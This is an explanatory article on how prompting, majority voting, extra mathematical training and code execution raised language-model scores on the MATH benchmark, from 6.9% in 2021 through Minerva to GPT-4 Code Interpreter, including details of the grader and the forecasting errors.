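# How Prompting and Training Methods Change Scores on the MATH Benchmark

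## The MATH benchmark and its first scores in 2021

MATH is a benchmark of 12,500 competition mathematics problems for testing language models. A language model is a program that continues a text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it answers a question by continuing the question's text. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), and the best model they tried solved 6.9% of the test problems. In January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the testing company Vals AI's *MATH 500* leaderboard, which covers 500 of the problems, with 96.4%. By then Vals AI had stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores had saturated.

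Models improved greatly over those years, but researchers also found better ways of getting answers out of them, and a single percentage reflects both. In Vals AI's results, for example, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 76.8% in its ordinary mode and 91.6% in the mode where it reasons at length before answering. An elicitation method is everything an evaluator does to get answers from a given model: the prompt, any tools, the number of attempts, the limit on tokens and the rule for choosing the final answer. The 2021 experiments already varied both the elicitation method and the model, so any attempt to work out how much each contributed to the rise on MATH should start with those first scores.

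### The problems and how the grader marks them

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the problems come from American high-school competitions such as the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the harder AIME. They set aside 7,500 problems for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, intermediate algebra, and precalculus. Each problem also has a difficulty level from 1 to 5 relative to others in its subject, so a level 5 prealgebra problem can be easier than a level 3 precalculus problem. The opening questions of the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, are often level 1, while AIME problems are level 5. The dataset supplies diagrams as drawing code, so a model that reads only text can attempt geometry.

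One of the easier problems is to find how many different pairs of marbles a boy can choose from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles. The answer is 7, because there is one pair with two yellow marbles and there are six pairs with two different colours. A harder problem is to find the product of the real parts of the two complex solutions of x² + 2x = i, which is (1 − √2)/2. Few of the problems can be solved by directly applying a formula from the school syllabus, so the solver usually has to find an approach first.

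Every problem has a worked solution with its final answer inside a LaTeX `\boxed{}` command. The original grader extracts the boxed answer from the model's output, standardizes its notation and compares it with the reference answer. It ignores spaces, accepts answers with or without units, treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number, and allows the factors of a polynomial in any order. Hendrycks and colleagues dealt with other variation in advance by writing the reference answers to fixed conventions, such as giving probabilities as simplified fractions and polynomials in decreasing order of degree.

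The grading function compares strings of characters and does very little algebra. The software library AG2 reuses it as *is_equiv*, and the documentation lists the formatting differences it ignores: units, fractions, square roots and superfluous LaTeX. A model that writes the answer above as 1/2 − √2/2 is correct but can still be marked wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues judged that their rules covered nearly all such cases in practice, though Vals AI later chose a different parser that it found much more reliable.

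The grader also does not check the reasoning. One problem in the paper asks for the smallest value of (a² + b²)/(a − b) when a > b > 0 and ab = 8. A GPT-2 model wrote a chain of false inequalities and ended on 8, which happens to be correct, so its answer would get full credit.

The origin of the problems is disputed. Hendrycks and colleagues credited them to the Mathematical Association of America, which runs the AMC and the AIME, and argued that their reuse was lawful. Art of Problem Solving (2025), a company that teaches competition mathematics online, sent a takedown notice claiming that over 10,000 of the 12,500 problems in MATH closely matched problems in Alcumus, its practice system, and that its staff had written all the solutions. The company's examples include a precalculus problem that it says a staff member wrote in April 2019. If that is right, some of the problems in MATH never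 appeared in a competition. The *Dataset Card for Mathematics Aptitude Test of Heuristics (MATH) dataset* on Hugging Face, which hosted the main public copy, now shows only the description, and access to the data is disabled.

### Six people and twenty problems

For a human comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues drew 20 problems at random from the test set and gave six people an hour to solve them without a calculator. A student who dislikes mathematics got 8 right, or 40%. One who was ambivalent about it got 13, and two who like it got 14 and 15. A veteran of the US national olympiad and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad each got 18, or 90%.

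The paper offers the test only as a rough guide, and the results are too limited to establish the human range on MATH, though people often cite them that way. All six participants were university computer science students. Four were authors of the paper, and the other two were friends or acquaintances of the authors. With only 20 problems, each is worth five percentage points. By the usual statistical formula, a score of 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate of about 70% to 97%, and 8 out of 20 with a rate of about 22% to 61%.

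The human scores also depended on how they were elicited. Participants had an hour for 20 problems, or three minutes each, and the gold medallist's two misses were arithmetic slips. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that an expert with enough time should in theory get everything right. More time or a calculator would have changed the scores.

### Changing the model and changing the question

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model tested in 2021, has 175 billion parameters. A base model is one that has been trained only to predict text, and not yet to follow instructions or to reason. Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as the 7,500 MATH training problems and their solutions. This changes the weights, so strictly speaking it produces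 a different model.

The other methods change how an evaluator queries the model, not its weights. Few-shot prompting places a few solved examples before the question. Lambert explains in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that base models need these examples because they continue patterns and cannot reliably handle a question without examples; evaluators typically supplied three to eight, sometimes more. A chain of thought is a series of reasoning steps that the model writes before its final answer. An evaluator can ask for one in the instructions or include worked steps in the examples.

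Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the most probable token, so repeated attempts are essentially the same. At higher temperatures the attempts differ, and the evaluator has to decide how to handle several attempts at one problem.

- pass@1 is the share of problems that the model solves with a single attempt, often averaged over several samples.
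- pass@k is the share for which at least one of k attempts is correct.
- Majority voting, written maj@k, samples k solutions and submits the most common final answer.
- Best-of-N samples N solutions and submits the one that a reward model ranks highest. A reward model is a second model trained to score outputs.

Pass@1, pass@k, majority voting and best-of-n can give very different scores for the same model. Suppose a model writes ten solutions to one problem and two are correct. Its pass@1 on that problem is 20%. The standard estimate of pass@5 is the chance that five solutions drawn from the ten include a correct one. With n samples of which c are correct, the formula for pass@k is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. In this example, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. Now suppose three of the eight wrong solutions give the same answer. Majority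 voting then selects a wrong answer and scores zero. Best-of-10 gets full marks if the reward model ranks one of the two correct solutions first, and zero otherwise.

The 78% is also a different kind of score from the rest, because pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the attempts, five in this case, is correct. Identifying the correct attempt requires the answer key, whereas majority voting and best-of-N select a single answer without it. Temperature affects all of these measures. Lambert notes that raising it can lower pass@1 and raise pass@100, since each attempt is less likely to be correct but a more varied set of attempts is more likely to include a correct answer.

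Researchers can use a reward model to pick among finished solutions, as in best-of-N, which leaves the weights of the model that generated them unchanged. They can also use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that changes those weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

In 2023, OpenAI researchers moved 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems into training and kept the other 500 for testing. Evaluators now use this subset, called MATH-500, more often than the full test set.

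### The 2021 experiments

Hendrycks and colleagues tested two families of OpenAI models in different ways. The older family, GPT-2, came in four sizes, from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The team first trained these models on AMPS, a 23-gigabyte collection of easier exercises they had assembled for this purpose. AMPS contains over 100,000 problems from the teaching site Khan Academy and about 5 million that the team generated with scripts in Mathematica, a computer algebra program. They then fine-tuned each model on the MATH training problems. Half of the training texts paired a problem with its final answer, and the other half paired it with its full solution. In the main test, the prompt ended with "Final Answer:", so the model had to answer immediately.

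GPT-3 was available only through OpenAI's interface, which did not allow training on a dataset as large as AMPS, so it was tested mainly with few-shot prompting. The prompt contained eight problems with correct answers but no worked steps, which would have taken up too much space. The temperature was 0, and replies were limited to 20 tokens, which is enough for a fraction or a short expression but far too few for a derivation.

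| Model | Training on mathematics | Form of the query | MATH score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1B | AMPS, then MATH | answer only | 5.4% |
| GPT-2, 1.5B | MATH only | answer only | 5.5% |
| GPT-2, 1.5B | AMPS, then MATH | answer only | 6.9% |
| GPT-2, 1.5B | AMPS, then MATH | full solution first | 5.3% |
| GPT-3, "13B" | none added | eight examples, 20 tokens | 3.0% |
| GPT-3, "13B" | MATH only | answer only | 5.6% |
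| GPT-3, 175B | none added | eight examples, 20 tokens | 5.2% |

(B stands for billions of parameters. The 5.5% comes from an earlier workshop version of the paper, in which Hendrycks and colleagues tried the largest GPT-2 without AMPS.)

The largest GPT-3 scored lower than the largest GPT-2, despite having more than a hundred times as many parameters. This is weak evidence about which model knew more mathematics, because GPT-2 had trained on millions of exercises and thousands of problems from the benchmark itself, while GPT-3 had seen only eight problems. The smaller GPT-3 gives a fairer idea of the effect of training, because it was tested both with and without fine-tuning on MATH. Fine-tuning raised its score from 3.0% to 5.6%, slightly above the score of the much larger GPT-3 without fine-tuning. Some of that gain may come from learning the answer format the grader requires, and the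 experiment cannot separate this from improvement in mathematics. The paper's table gives the fine-tuned score as 5.6%, but its text gives 5.2%.

The size of the smaller GPT-3 model is uncertain. The paper lists it at about 13 billion parameters, while the workshop version has a 2.7-billion-parameter model in its place, with a score of 2.9%. OpenAI sold the model as Curie without stating its size at the time. EleutherAI ran Curie on several standard tests and found that its results were similar to those OpenAI had published for a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3. A user later quoted OpenAI's model index, which gave the same size, in the OpenAI forum thread *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?*. The 13-billion figure is therefore probably wrong, and the error would distort any trend between model size and score drawn from the GPT-3 results.

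These scores are close enough that chance could explain some of the differences. On 5,000 problems, a score near 6% has a margin of error of about 0.7 points either way. The extra exercises raised accuracy from 5.5% to 6.9%, a larger gain than chance would readily explain. The evidence that worked solutions help is weaker. Hendrycks and colleagues reported that including them in the training data raised accuracy by a relative 10%, but that is a rise from 6.3% to 6.9%, and two samples of this size could easily differ by that much by chance.

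The largest GPT-2 model solved around 15% of level 1 problems, the easiest, and 4% of level 5 problems, the hardest. Its confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. Confidence, measured as the average probability the model assigned to the tokens of its answer, was often near 100% regardless of the answer. A correct answer had higher confidence than an incorrect one 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Choosing the best of many sampled answers would therefore have required a better measure than the model's own probabilities.

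### Why writing out the solution lowered the score

Hendrycks and colleagues found that the largest GPT-2 model's accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3% when it wrote out a solution before its boxed answer. To prompt for the solution, they changed the end of the prompt from "Final Answer:" to "Full Solution:". They had expected that this might help, since people solve competition problems on paper. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing a solution gives it more computation to find the answer than answering straight away.

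They hypothesized a snowball effect as the explanation but did not test it directly. The model predicts each token from all the text before it, including its own output, so once it writes a false step, what follows builds on that step.

In another experiment, the team fine-tuned the 0.7-billion-parameter GPT-2 to use part of the reference solution as a hint, then gave it similar hints and asked for the final answer. The model scored 6.4% with no hint and about 40% with the whole solution except the answer. One would expect such a large gain if the model's own faulty steps were the problem. But even with the fullest hint, it failed on more than half of the problems, so it had trouble using a correct derivation as well as producing one. In some of the problems, though, the last step takes real work.

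The comparison also changed more than the form of the query. For both kinds of output, the team used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts and extends them in parallel. It kept 20 partial texts for direct answers and 10 for full solutions. I doubt this difference explains the whole drop, but it may have contributed.

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded only that writing out solutions did not help models at the time, and that it might help once the models' own steps no longer led them to wrong answers. Google Research's *Minerva* showed in 2022 that writing out solutions could help a much larger model.

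### The estimate of 10^35 parameters

The best-known number in the paper is 10^35, roughly the number of parameters a model would need to reach 40% if accuracy kept rising with size at the observed rate. The student who dislikes mathematics scored 40%.

The estimate that a model would need roughly 10^35 parameters to score 40% assumes a log-linear trend, in which each tenfold increase in parameters adds the same number of percentage points. The paper does not give the fitted line, but its two end points are enough to reproduce the estimate. GPT-2's score rose from 5.4% to 6.9% between the 0.1 and 1.5 billion parameter models. That factor of 15 equals 1.18 tenfold increases, so each tenfold increase adds about 1.3 points. Getting from 6.9% to 40% takes another 33 points, or about 26 tenfold increases, which brings 1.5 billion parameters to roughly 10^35, compared with fewer than 2 × 10^11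 in GPT-3.

The exponent is very sensitive to noise because the slope is calculated entirely from a gain of 1.5 points. Sampling error alone makes any gain from about 0.6 to 2.4 points plausible. A gain of 2.4 points would give about 10^25 parameters, and a gain of 0.6 would give more than 10^70. Even 10^25 parameters is tens of trillions of times the size of GPT-3, so building larger versions of the same model was still not a practical way to reach 40%.

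The projection varied only the number of parameters. It held fixed the model design, the training text, the fine-tuning and the elicitation method, in which the model answered immediately, submitted one answer per problem and had no calculator or code. It also assumed that the line would stay straight over 26 tenfold increases in size, although the data covered little more than one. The paper's own results show that some of these fixed factors mattered. Adding the AMPS exercises raised the largest GPT-2's score by 1.4 points, which the workshop version equated with a fifteenfold increase in size.

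Hendrycks and colleagues said that reaching 40% would take more than scale, and called for "new algorithmic advancements" from the research community. They had tested written working on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, where it lowered the score, but had tested a model with 175 billion parameters only on immediate answers. The paper has no score for the larger model with written working, although that test would have been easy to add to their experiments.

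## Minerva, 2022: written reasoning and majority voting

In June 2022, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reported a score of 50.3% on MATH, up from the previous published high of 6.9%. Google researchers achieved this with Minerva, a model they made by training an existing language model, PaLM, on a large amount of mathematical text. They also had the model write out a solution before answering, a method that had lowered GPT-2's score in 2021. To score 50.3%, Minerva wrote 64 solutions to each problem and submitted the most common answer. With one solution per problem, it scored 33.6%.

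### Why written steps began to help

Written steps give a model more tokens to compute with and let it build on its own results. Each intermediate result it writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the rest, so one long calculation becomes a series of short ones.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got such steps from a model without training it by adding written reasoning to each example in an ordinary few-shot prompt. One example asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys two cans of 3. The ordinary prompt gives only the answer, 11, while the new one also includes the reasoning that two cans hold 6 balls and 5 + 6 = 11. The model continues the pattern, writing out its reasoning before answering the next question. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems much easier than MATH, eight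 such examples more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models.

They also tested whether the extra tokens alone were responsible for the improvement. Accuracy was about the same as with the ordinary prompt when the examples contained a row of dots in place of the reasoning, and also when the reasoning came after the answer. The steps therefore had to contain something useful and come before the answer, so that the answer could depend on them.

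The written steps also have to be mostly correct. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, each with the same independent chance of being right. If that chance is 80%, all ten steps are right only 11% of the time. At 95% the figure is 60%, and at 99% it is 90%. In real solutions, some errors cancel out and a model sometimes notices its mistakes, but the arithmetic explains how a modest improvement in each step can produce a large improvement in the final score, and how a weak model can do better by answering at once.

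Wei and colleagues found that smaller models prompted to reason step by step wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and scored lower than they did with ordinary prompts. The method began to raise scores only at around 100 billion parameters. The GPT-2 model that scored lower on MATH when it wrote out solutions before answering had 1.5 billion parameters.

### Voting on the final answer

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed self-consistency, which is majority voting over solutions with written reasoning. The method needs no further training and no second model. Only the final answers count as votes, so the reasoning in each solution can differ.

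"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" tested majority voting on the hypothesis that correct solutions agree with one another more than incorrect ones do. Different valid methods reach the same answer, while mistakes can produce many different ones. With 40 samples per problem, voting raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. UL2, a much weaker model with 20 billion parameters, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Weighting each vote by the model's length-adjusted probability for the solution made almost no difference.

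Majority voting can select the right answer even when most of a model's solutions are wrong. The marble problem from the MATH paper asks how many different pairs can be chosen from six marbles, three of which are identical yellow ones, and the correct answer is 7. Suppose a model writes ten solutions and four of them reach 7. Two others treat the yellow marbles as distinct and get 15, and the remaining four give 6, 9, 10 and 12. The vote selects 7 because no other answer appears more than twice.

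Now suppose that five of the six wrong solutions leave out the pair of yellow marbles and count only the pairs of different colours, which gives 6. The model still gets the problem right four times out of ten, but 6 now has five votes, so the answer chosen by voting is wrong.

Let p be the probability that a sampled solution gives the right answer and q the probability that it gives the most common wrong answer. With enough samples, the vote is right if p is greater than q and wrong if p is less than q. The right answer doesn't need more than half of the votes, so "majority" is slightly misleading. In an example from Mishra-Sharma's course slides, *Quantifying LLM Scientific Capabilities*, a model adds √144 and √81 sixteen times and gets the right answer, 21, only five times. The vote still succeeds because the wrong answers split into groups of four, four and three. If one of the five correct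 attempts had instead given either of the two more common wrong answers, the vote would have failed.

Voting can also make a correct answer less likely. If p is 30% and q is 50%, a single attempt succeeds 30% of the time, while a vote over many attempts almost never does. Voting raises the score on a whole benchmark only if the gains on some problems exceed the losses on others.

The number of samples needed depends on the gap between p and q, the probabilities of the two most common answers. Lewkowycz and colleagues derived a rough worst-case estimate of 4/(p − q)² samples to identify the more common answer with 95% confidence. A gap of 25 percentage points requires 64 samples, and a gap of 10 points requires 400. Once the most common answer is clear, further samples don't change the result. On MATH, 64 samples gave 97% of the accuracy that Minerva reached with a much larger number.

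### Minerva's training and prompt

Lewkowycz and colleagues continued training all three sizes of PaLM, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, on a collection of 38.5 billion tokens. About half came from web pages containing mathematics and half from scientific preprints, with a small share of general text. The team kept the formulas when cleaning the web pages. Many earlier collections of web text had lost them, so models trained on those collections saw a lot of mathematical writing without its formulas.

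The prompt consisted of four problems from the MATH training set with their worked solutions. The problems were about the domain of an expression, a determinant, a man lifting weights and a pair of linear equations. Each solution ended by stating the final answer in the same wording, so that the grader could find it. The model could write up to 512 tokens, compared with 20 for GPT-3 in the 2021 tests. It had no calculator and could not run code.

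For the single-solution scores, the team set the temperature to 0. Voting needs varied solutions, so for that they raised it to 0.6.

| Parameters | PaLM, one solution | Minerva, one solution | Minerva, voting | Solutions per vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% | 256 |
| 62B | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% | 256 |
| 540B | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% | 64 |

With majority voting, the 62-billion-parameter Minerva model passed 40%, a score that required roughly 10^35 parameters in the 2021 projection. Even the largest Minerva model scored below 40% when it generated only one solution per problem.

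Voting also raised the score more than a large increase in model size did. The 62B model with voting beat the 540B model with one solution by almost ten points. But computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so generating 256 solutions with the 62B model took about 30 times as much computation as generating one with the 540B model. The comparison also slightly favors the smaller model, because it trained on 109 billion tokens of the new collection, while the 540B model trained on only 26 billion, less than one full pass.

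### How much came from training and how much from voting

For the largest model, the additional mathematical training raised the score from 8.8% to 33.6%, a gain of 24.8 points. Majority voting added another 16.7 points, bringing the score to 50.3%. Together, these two gains account for all but about two points of the rise from GPT-2's 6.9%. The remainder is the combined effect of a far larger model, a different prompt, no fine-tuning on MATH, and a grader that recognized more equivalent answers, which added about a point.

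The effect of the prompt is harder to isolate. PaLM and Minerva both wrote out their solutions, so the 24.8 points measure what the training added for models that were already writing steps. Lewkowycz and colleagues gave no MATH score for Minerva answering immediately, so it is unknown how much of the 33.6% depended on the written solutions.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the training improved the steps themselves. PaLM already reasoned fairly well about everyday word problems, and the mathematical training raised the largest model's GSM8K score only from 56.5% to 58.8%. The same training almost quadrupled its MATH score. Apparently, PaLM could already write useful steps for everyday problems but had to read more mathematical text before it could do so for topics such as determinants. The 62B model fits this explanation less well, since it also gained 19 points on GSM8K.

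Learning the answer format probably explains little of the gain. Fine-tuning the 8B version of PaLM on the MATH training problems, which teach the format directly, raised its score from 1.5% to only 5.6%. Minerva at the same size scored 14.1% without this fine-tuning and slightly lower with it.

Minerva may also have seen the test problems during training. The researchers took 100 problems that the 62B model had solved with the largest shares of the vote and searched the mathematical web pages for similar text. They read the 250 closest passages and found none of the problems. They also reworded 20 solved problems or changed the numbers, and accuracy showed no clear drop. Both checks are small, and the search did not cover PaLM's original training data. But PaLM scored 8.8% at best, so anything it had memorized from that data helped it little before the new training.

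The gain from voting is easier to measure because the model and prompt stay the same. If anything, comparing voting with a single solution at temperature 0 understates the gain. Under a stricter version of the grader, the 62B model scored 26.5% at temperature 0 but only 21.8% at 0.6, the setting used for voting, because the added randomness made each solution less reliable. Voting over those less reliable solutions nearly doubled the score, to 42.0%. Submitting the solution to which the model assigned the highest probability scored 23.8%. Agreement between samples was a good guide to correctness, but the model's confidence was a poor one, as it had been for GPT-2, a model about forty times smaller.

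Voting still missed many correct answers that the model had produced. When the 62B model wrote 256 solutions per problem, at least one had the right answer on 84.5% of the problems, about twice the share that voting got right. On roughly a fifth of the problems, the right answer was among the five most common answers but not the most common. The researchers read a sample of cases in which only one of the 256 solutions had the right answer, and estimated that 30% of those solutions reached it by faulty reasoning. After allowing for this, they estimated that more than 68% of the problems had at least one sound solution.

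Bad reasoning was less common among ordinary single solutions. In a manual check of 100 problems, Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that about 8% of the 62B model's correct answers came from incorrect or incomplete reasoning. The estimate for level 5 problems was 30%, but it is imprecise because the check included only 20 problems at each level.

### The forecasts for June 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who co-created MATH, opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Participants predicted the best score on MATH as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) that their prediction for 2022 was 12.7%. The actual best score was 50.3%, far out in the tail of their distribution. They had not expected a score above 50% until 2025.

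Other forecasters also underestimated progress. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, to predict the score in 2026. Minerva's 50.3% in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. In the first round of another tournament, held around July 2022, experienced generalist forecasters put the 95th percentile for 2024 at 55%. Steinhardt's follow-up, *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), says this estimate was low mainly because they didn't foresee Minerva, although some may have run out of time.

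The forecast missed by so much partly because of timing. Google released Minerva on the day the forecasts came due. If it had come out a day later, the best published score would still have been 6.9%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic.

Elicitation explains a large part of the miss, but its exact share can't be calculated from the results. Voting accounts for 16.7 of the 37.6 points, or 44%. With one solution per problem, Minerva would still have beaten the forecast by 21 points, some unknown number of which came from writing out the solutions. If Minerva had scored 12.7% or less when answering immediately, the change in elicitation would have been enough to explain the entire miss.

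The same could be said of the training. PaLM scored 8.8% with the four worked examples, below the forecast, so written solutions alone did not produce the surprise. The training and the elicitation method each made the other more useful, so the gain can't be divided into separate shares for each. Steinhardt's analysis that July, *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, lists chain-of-thought prompting, more mathematical data, a larger model and voting as reasons for Minerva's success. It attributes almost 17 points to voting but gives no figure for chain-of-thought prompting on MATH.

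Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested davinci-002, OpenAI's latest public model at the time, under the same conditions, at a temperature of 0.2. It scored 19.1% with one solution per problem, so a publicly available model could already beat the forecast by six points without voting or Google's mathematical training. The largest GPT-3 had scored 5.2% in 2021 with eight examples and no written steps, but both the model and the prompt had changed since then, so this comparison cannot separate their effects either.

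The forecasters had little chance to allow for these methods because the contest closed at the end of September 2021, several months before the papers on chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency appeared. One reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that the only MATH results available were for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and a few-shot GPT-3, both tested without chain-of-thought prompting or voting. The reader argued that, with so few models and methods tried, the forecasters should have given a much wider range, with more than a 5% chance that the score would reach 80%. The reader admitted that they made this argument after seeing the result.

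## GPT-4, 2023: from 42% to 84% with prompts, code and voting

The next large jump on MATH came about a year after Minerva, in experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4. *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter...* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that can write and run Python, and listed GPT-4 without any special method at 42.2%. The scores in between don't support the conclusion that one model doubled its score because researchers found a better way to prompt it.

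| Setup | Answers per problem | MATH score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 42.2% |
| GPT-4, complex worked examples | 1 | 50.4% |
| GPT-4, progressive hints | 2.8 on average, one after another | 53.9% |
| GPT-4 Code Interpreter | 1 | 69.7% |
| Code Interpreter, asked to verify by code | 1 | 73.5% |
| Code Interpreter, verification and weighted voting | 16 | 84.3% |

Zhou and colleagues ran only the three Code Interpreter experiments. They took the GPT-4 scores from earlier publications, so the gap between GPT-4 and Code Interpreter may partly reflect differences in prompts and graders.

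### Complex examples and progressive hints

The scores of 50.4% and 53.9% come from Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Progressive-Hint Prompting Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They got the 50.4% with a few-shot prompt called Complex CoT, whose examples are especially complex questions with worked solutions. This prompt and the one behind the 42.2% both seem to have produced written steps, so the eight-point gap probably doesn't measure the value of written reasoning. Zhou and colleagues labelled the higher score "CoT", for chain of thought, and the lower one simply "GPT-4", but Zheng and colleagues also list the lower score, which they give as 42.5%, as a chain-of-thought result.

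Progressive-hint prompting gives the model its own earlier answers as hints, so it doesn't require the answer key. The model first solves the problem without hints. The evaluator then asks the question again, with a note that the answer is near the one the model just gave. The evaluator keeps asking, adding each new answer to the hints, until two answers in a row agree, and then submits that answer.

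A model could copy its hint, so the worked examples in the prompt include wrong hints as well as right ones. One example asks how many trees some workers planted, and the answer is 6. It appears once with the hint 6 and again with the hints 10 and 8, and the worked solution still arrives at 6. Zheng and colleagues tested these examples with an older OpenAI model on GSM8K, the set of school word problems. The model scored 67.0% without hints, 68.6% when the examples contained only correct hints, and 71.6% with both kinds.

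On MATH, the hints raised GPT-4's score by 3.5 points, with gains ranging from 2.2 points in prealgebra to 6.1 in number theory. The process needs two matching answers, so it takes at least two calls to the model. GPT-4 averaged 2.85 calls. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 3.7 and gained 2.4 points.

Zheng and colleagues did not test whether a majority vote over three ordinary samples would have done as well on MATH. On GSM8K, they combined hints with voting and reported that 10 samples with hints matched 40 without them. But each sample with hints took more than two calls, so 10 samples took about 21.5 calls per problem. Twenty ordinary samples scored 77.7%, against 78.2% for the 10 with hints, so the advantage was only half a point for roughly the same number of calls.

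### Letting the model run code

Language models often make mistakes in arithmetic. Before Code Interpreter, researchers dealt with this by asking a model to write a program, running it in Python and taking the output as the answer. They did not return the output to the model, so it could not respond to an error message or an absurd result.

With Code Interpreter, which OpenAI offered in ChatGPT, the model writes some reasoning and a short program. The system runs the program and adds the output to the text, and the model continues with more text or code. Like a few-shot prompt, the Python tool is part of the elicitation method.

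One MATH problem is to find how long Jerry has to wait for a bus if buses come every 20 minutes starting at 5:13 a.m. and he arrives at 8:35. The model's first program gave a wait of −311 minutes. The model noted that a wait can't be negative and revised the program twice, but got 331 minutes both times. It then dropped that approach, divided the 202 minutes between 5:13 and 8:35 by 20, and subtracted the remainder, 2, from 20 to get the correct answer, 18 minutes. Zhou and colleagues call this process self-debugging.

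To measure how much code contributed, Zhou, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Code Interpreter with three different instructions. According to the 2024 conference version of their paper, the model scored 60.8% when told not to use code, 67.6% when allowed one block of code, and 69.7% with no restriction. Allowing one block therefore added 6.8 points (6.9 in the text of the 2023 version), and removing the restriction added another 2.1.

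A number theory problem shows why a single program may not be enough. The task is to find the smallest possible sum of two positive integers whose greatest common divisor is 6 and least common multiple is 126. Their product must be 6 × 126 = 756. Without code, the model listed pairs of factors of 756 and chose 21 and 36, whose greatest common divisor is only 3. With one block of code, it searched all the factor pairs and chose 27 and 28. The program ran correctly, but the model had left out the condition that both numbers must be multiples of 6. With unrestricted code, the model calculated the product, added that condition before searching, and found the correct answer, 18 + 42 = 60.

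### How much of the gain came from code

With code forbidden, Code Interpreter scored 60.8%, which is 18.6 points more than the 42.2% listed for GPT-4 and 6.9 points more than GPT-4 with progressive hints. Zhou and colleagues describe Code Interpreter as "an improved version of GPT-4", and different weights are the most likely reason for much of this gap. Running code added another 8.9 points, which brought the score to 69.7%. About two-thirds of the total rise from 42.2% therefore came with the switch to Code Interpreter.

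The estimate of 8.9 points for the contribution of code could be too low, because the model occasionally ran code on hard problems despite being told not to. It could also be too high, because forbidding code may handicap a model that developers have tuned to use it.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Challenging Math Problem Solving with GPT-4*, kept the model the same by connecting ordinary GPT-4 to Python themselves. They tested it on 1,192 problems from level 5, the hardest level in MATH, leaving out geometry. GPT-4 scored 28.7% when simply asked to solve the problem, and 37.7% and 39.6% with two prompts that asked for a single program. It scored 44.7% with their own system, MathChat, which lets the model exchange up to 15 messages with software that runs its code and returns the output or the error.

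With access to Python, the same model scored 9 to 16 points higher. Some of the 16 points may not have come from running code, because MathChat also had the model choose between several strategies, including solving the problem without Python. The gains also varied by subject. In number theory, MathChat raised the score from 28.6% to 60.4%. In algebra, both single-program prompts scored below the plain request, while MathChat scored 13 points above it. Zhou and colleagues found that code helped most on harder problems, so the gain across all of MATH would probably be smaller than on level 5.

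### Asking the model to check its answer

The next method, code-based self-verification, adds an instruction to use code to solve the problem step by step and then to verify the answer. If the check returns True, the model submits its answer. If it returns False, the model is supposed to revise the solution and check again. If the model can't find a suitable check, the result is Uncertain and the answer stands.

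In one example, the problem asks for the smallest positive integer x for which 100,000,000/x⁴ is less than 1. The model calculated the fourth root of 100,000,000, which is 100, and submitted it without a check. But the fraction equals exactly 1 at x = 100. When asked to verify, the model substituted 100 into the inequality and got False, then tried 101 and got True.

The instruction raised the score from 69.7% to 73.5%. When Zhou and colleagues instead asked the model to check its answer in plain language, the score fell by 0.4 points. That is 20 problems out of 5,000, too few to show that plain-language checks do harm, but they clearly did not produce a gain like the one from code.

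In one of the plain-language failures, the model had to add the values of 4n³ + 6n² + 4n + 1 for n from 8 to 23. It used a wrong formula and got 302,064. Each term equals (n + 1)⁴ − n⁴, so the correct sum is 24⁴ − 8⁴, or 327,680. To check its answer, the model wrote that it couldn't calculate the sum by hand, reviewed its method instead, and concluded that the result was likely correct. A short program that added the sixteen terms would have exposed the mistake.

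The 3.9-point gain may not be entirely due to verification. The full instruction in the 2024 version also requires code in every sub-step, and the model ran more code under it. Zhou and colleagues did not separate the effect of running more code from that of checking the final answer. They found gains of similar size in two much weaker open models. With the verification prompt, CodeLlama-7B went from 6.6% to 10.2%, and CodeLlama-34B from 9.1% to 13.4%.

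### Results by subject

| Subject | GPT-4, hints | Code Interpreter | With code check | 16 samples, plain vote, no check | 16 samples, check and weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prealgebra | 73.8% | 86.3% | 86.5% | 90.8% | 91.6% |
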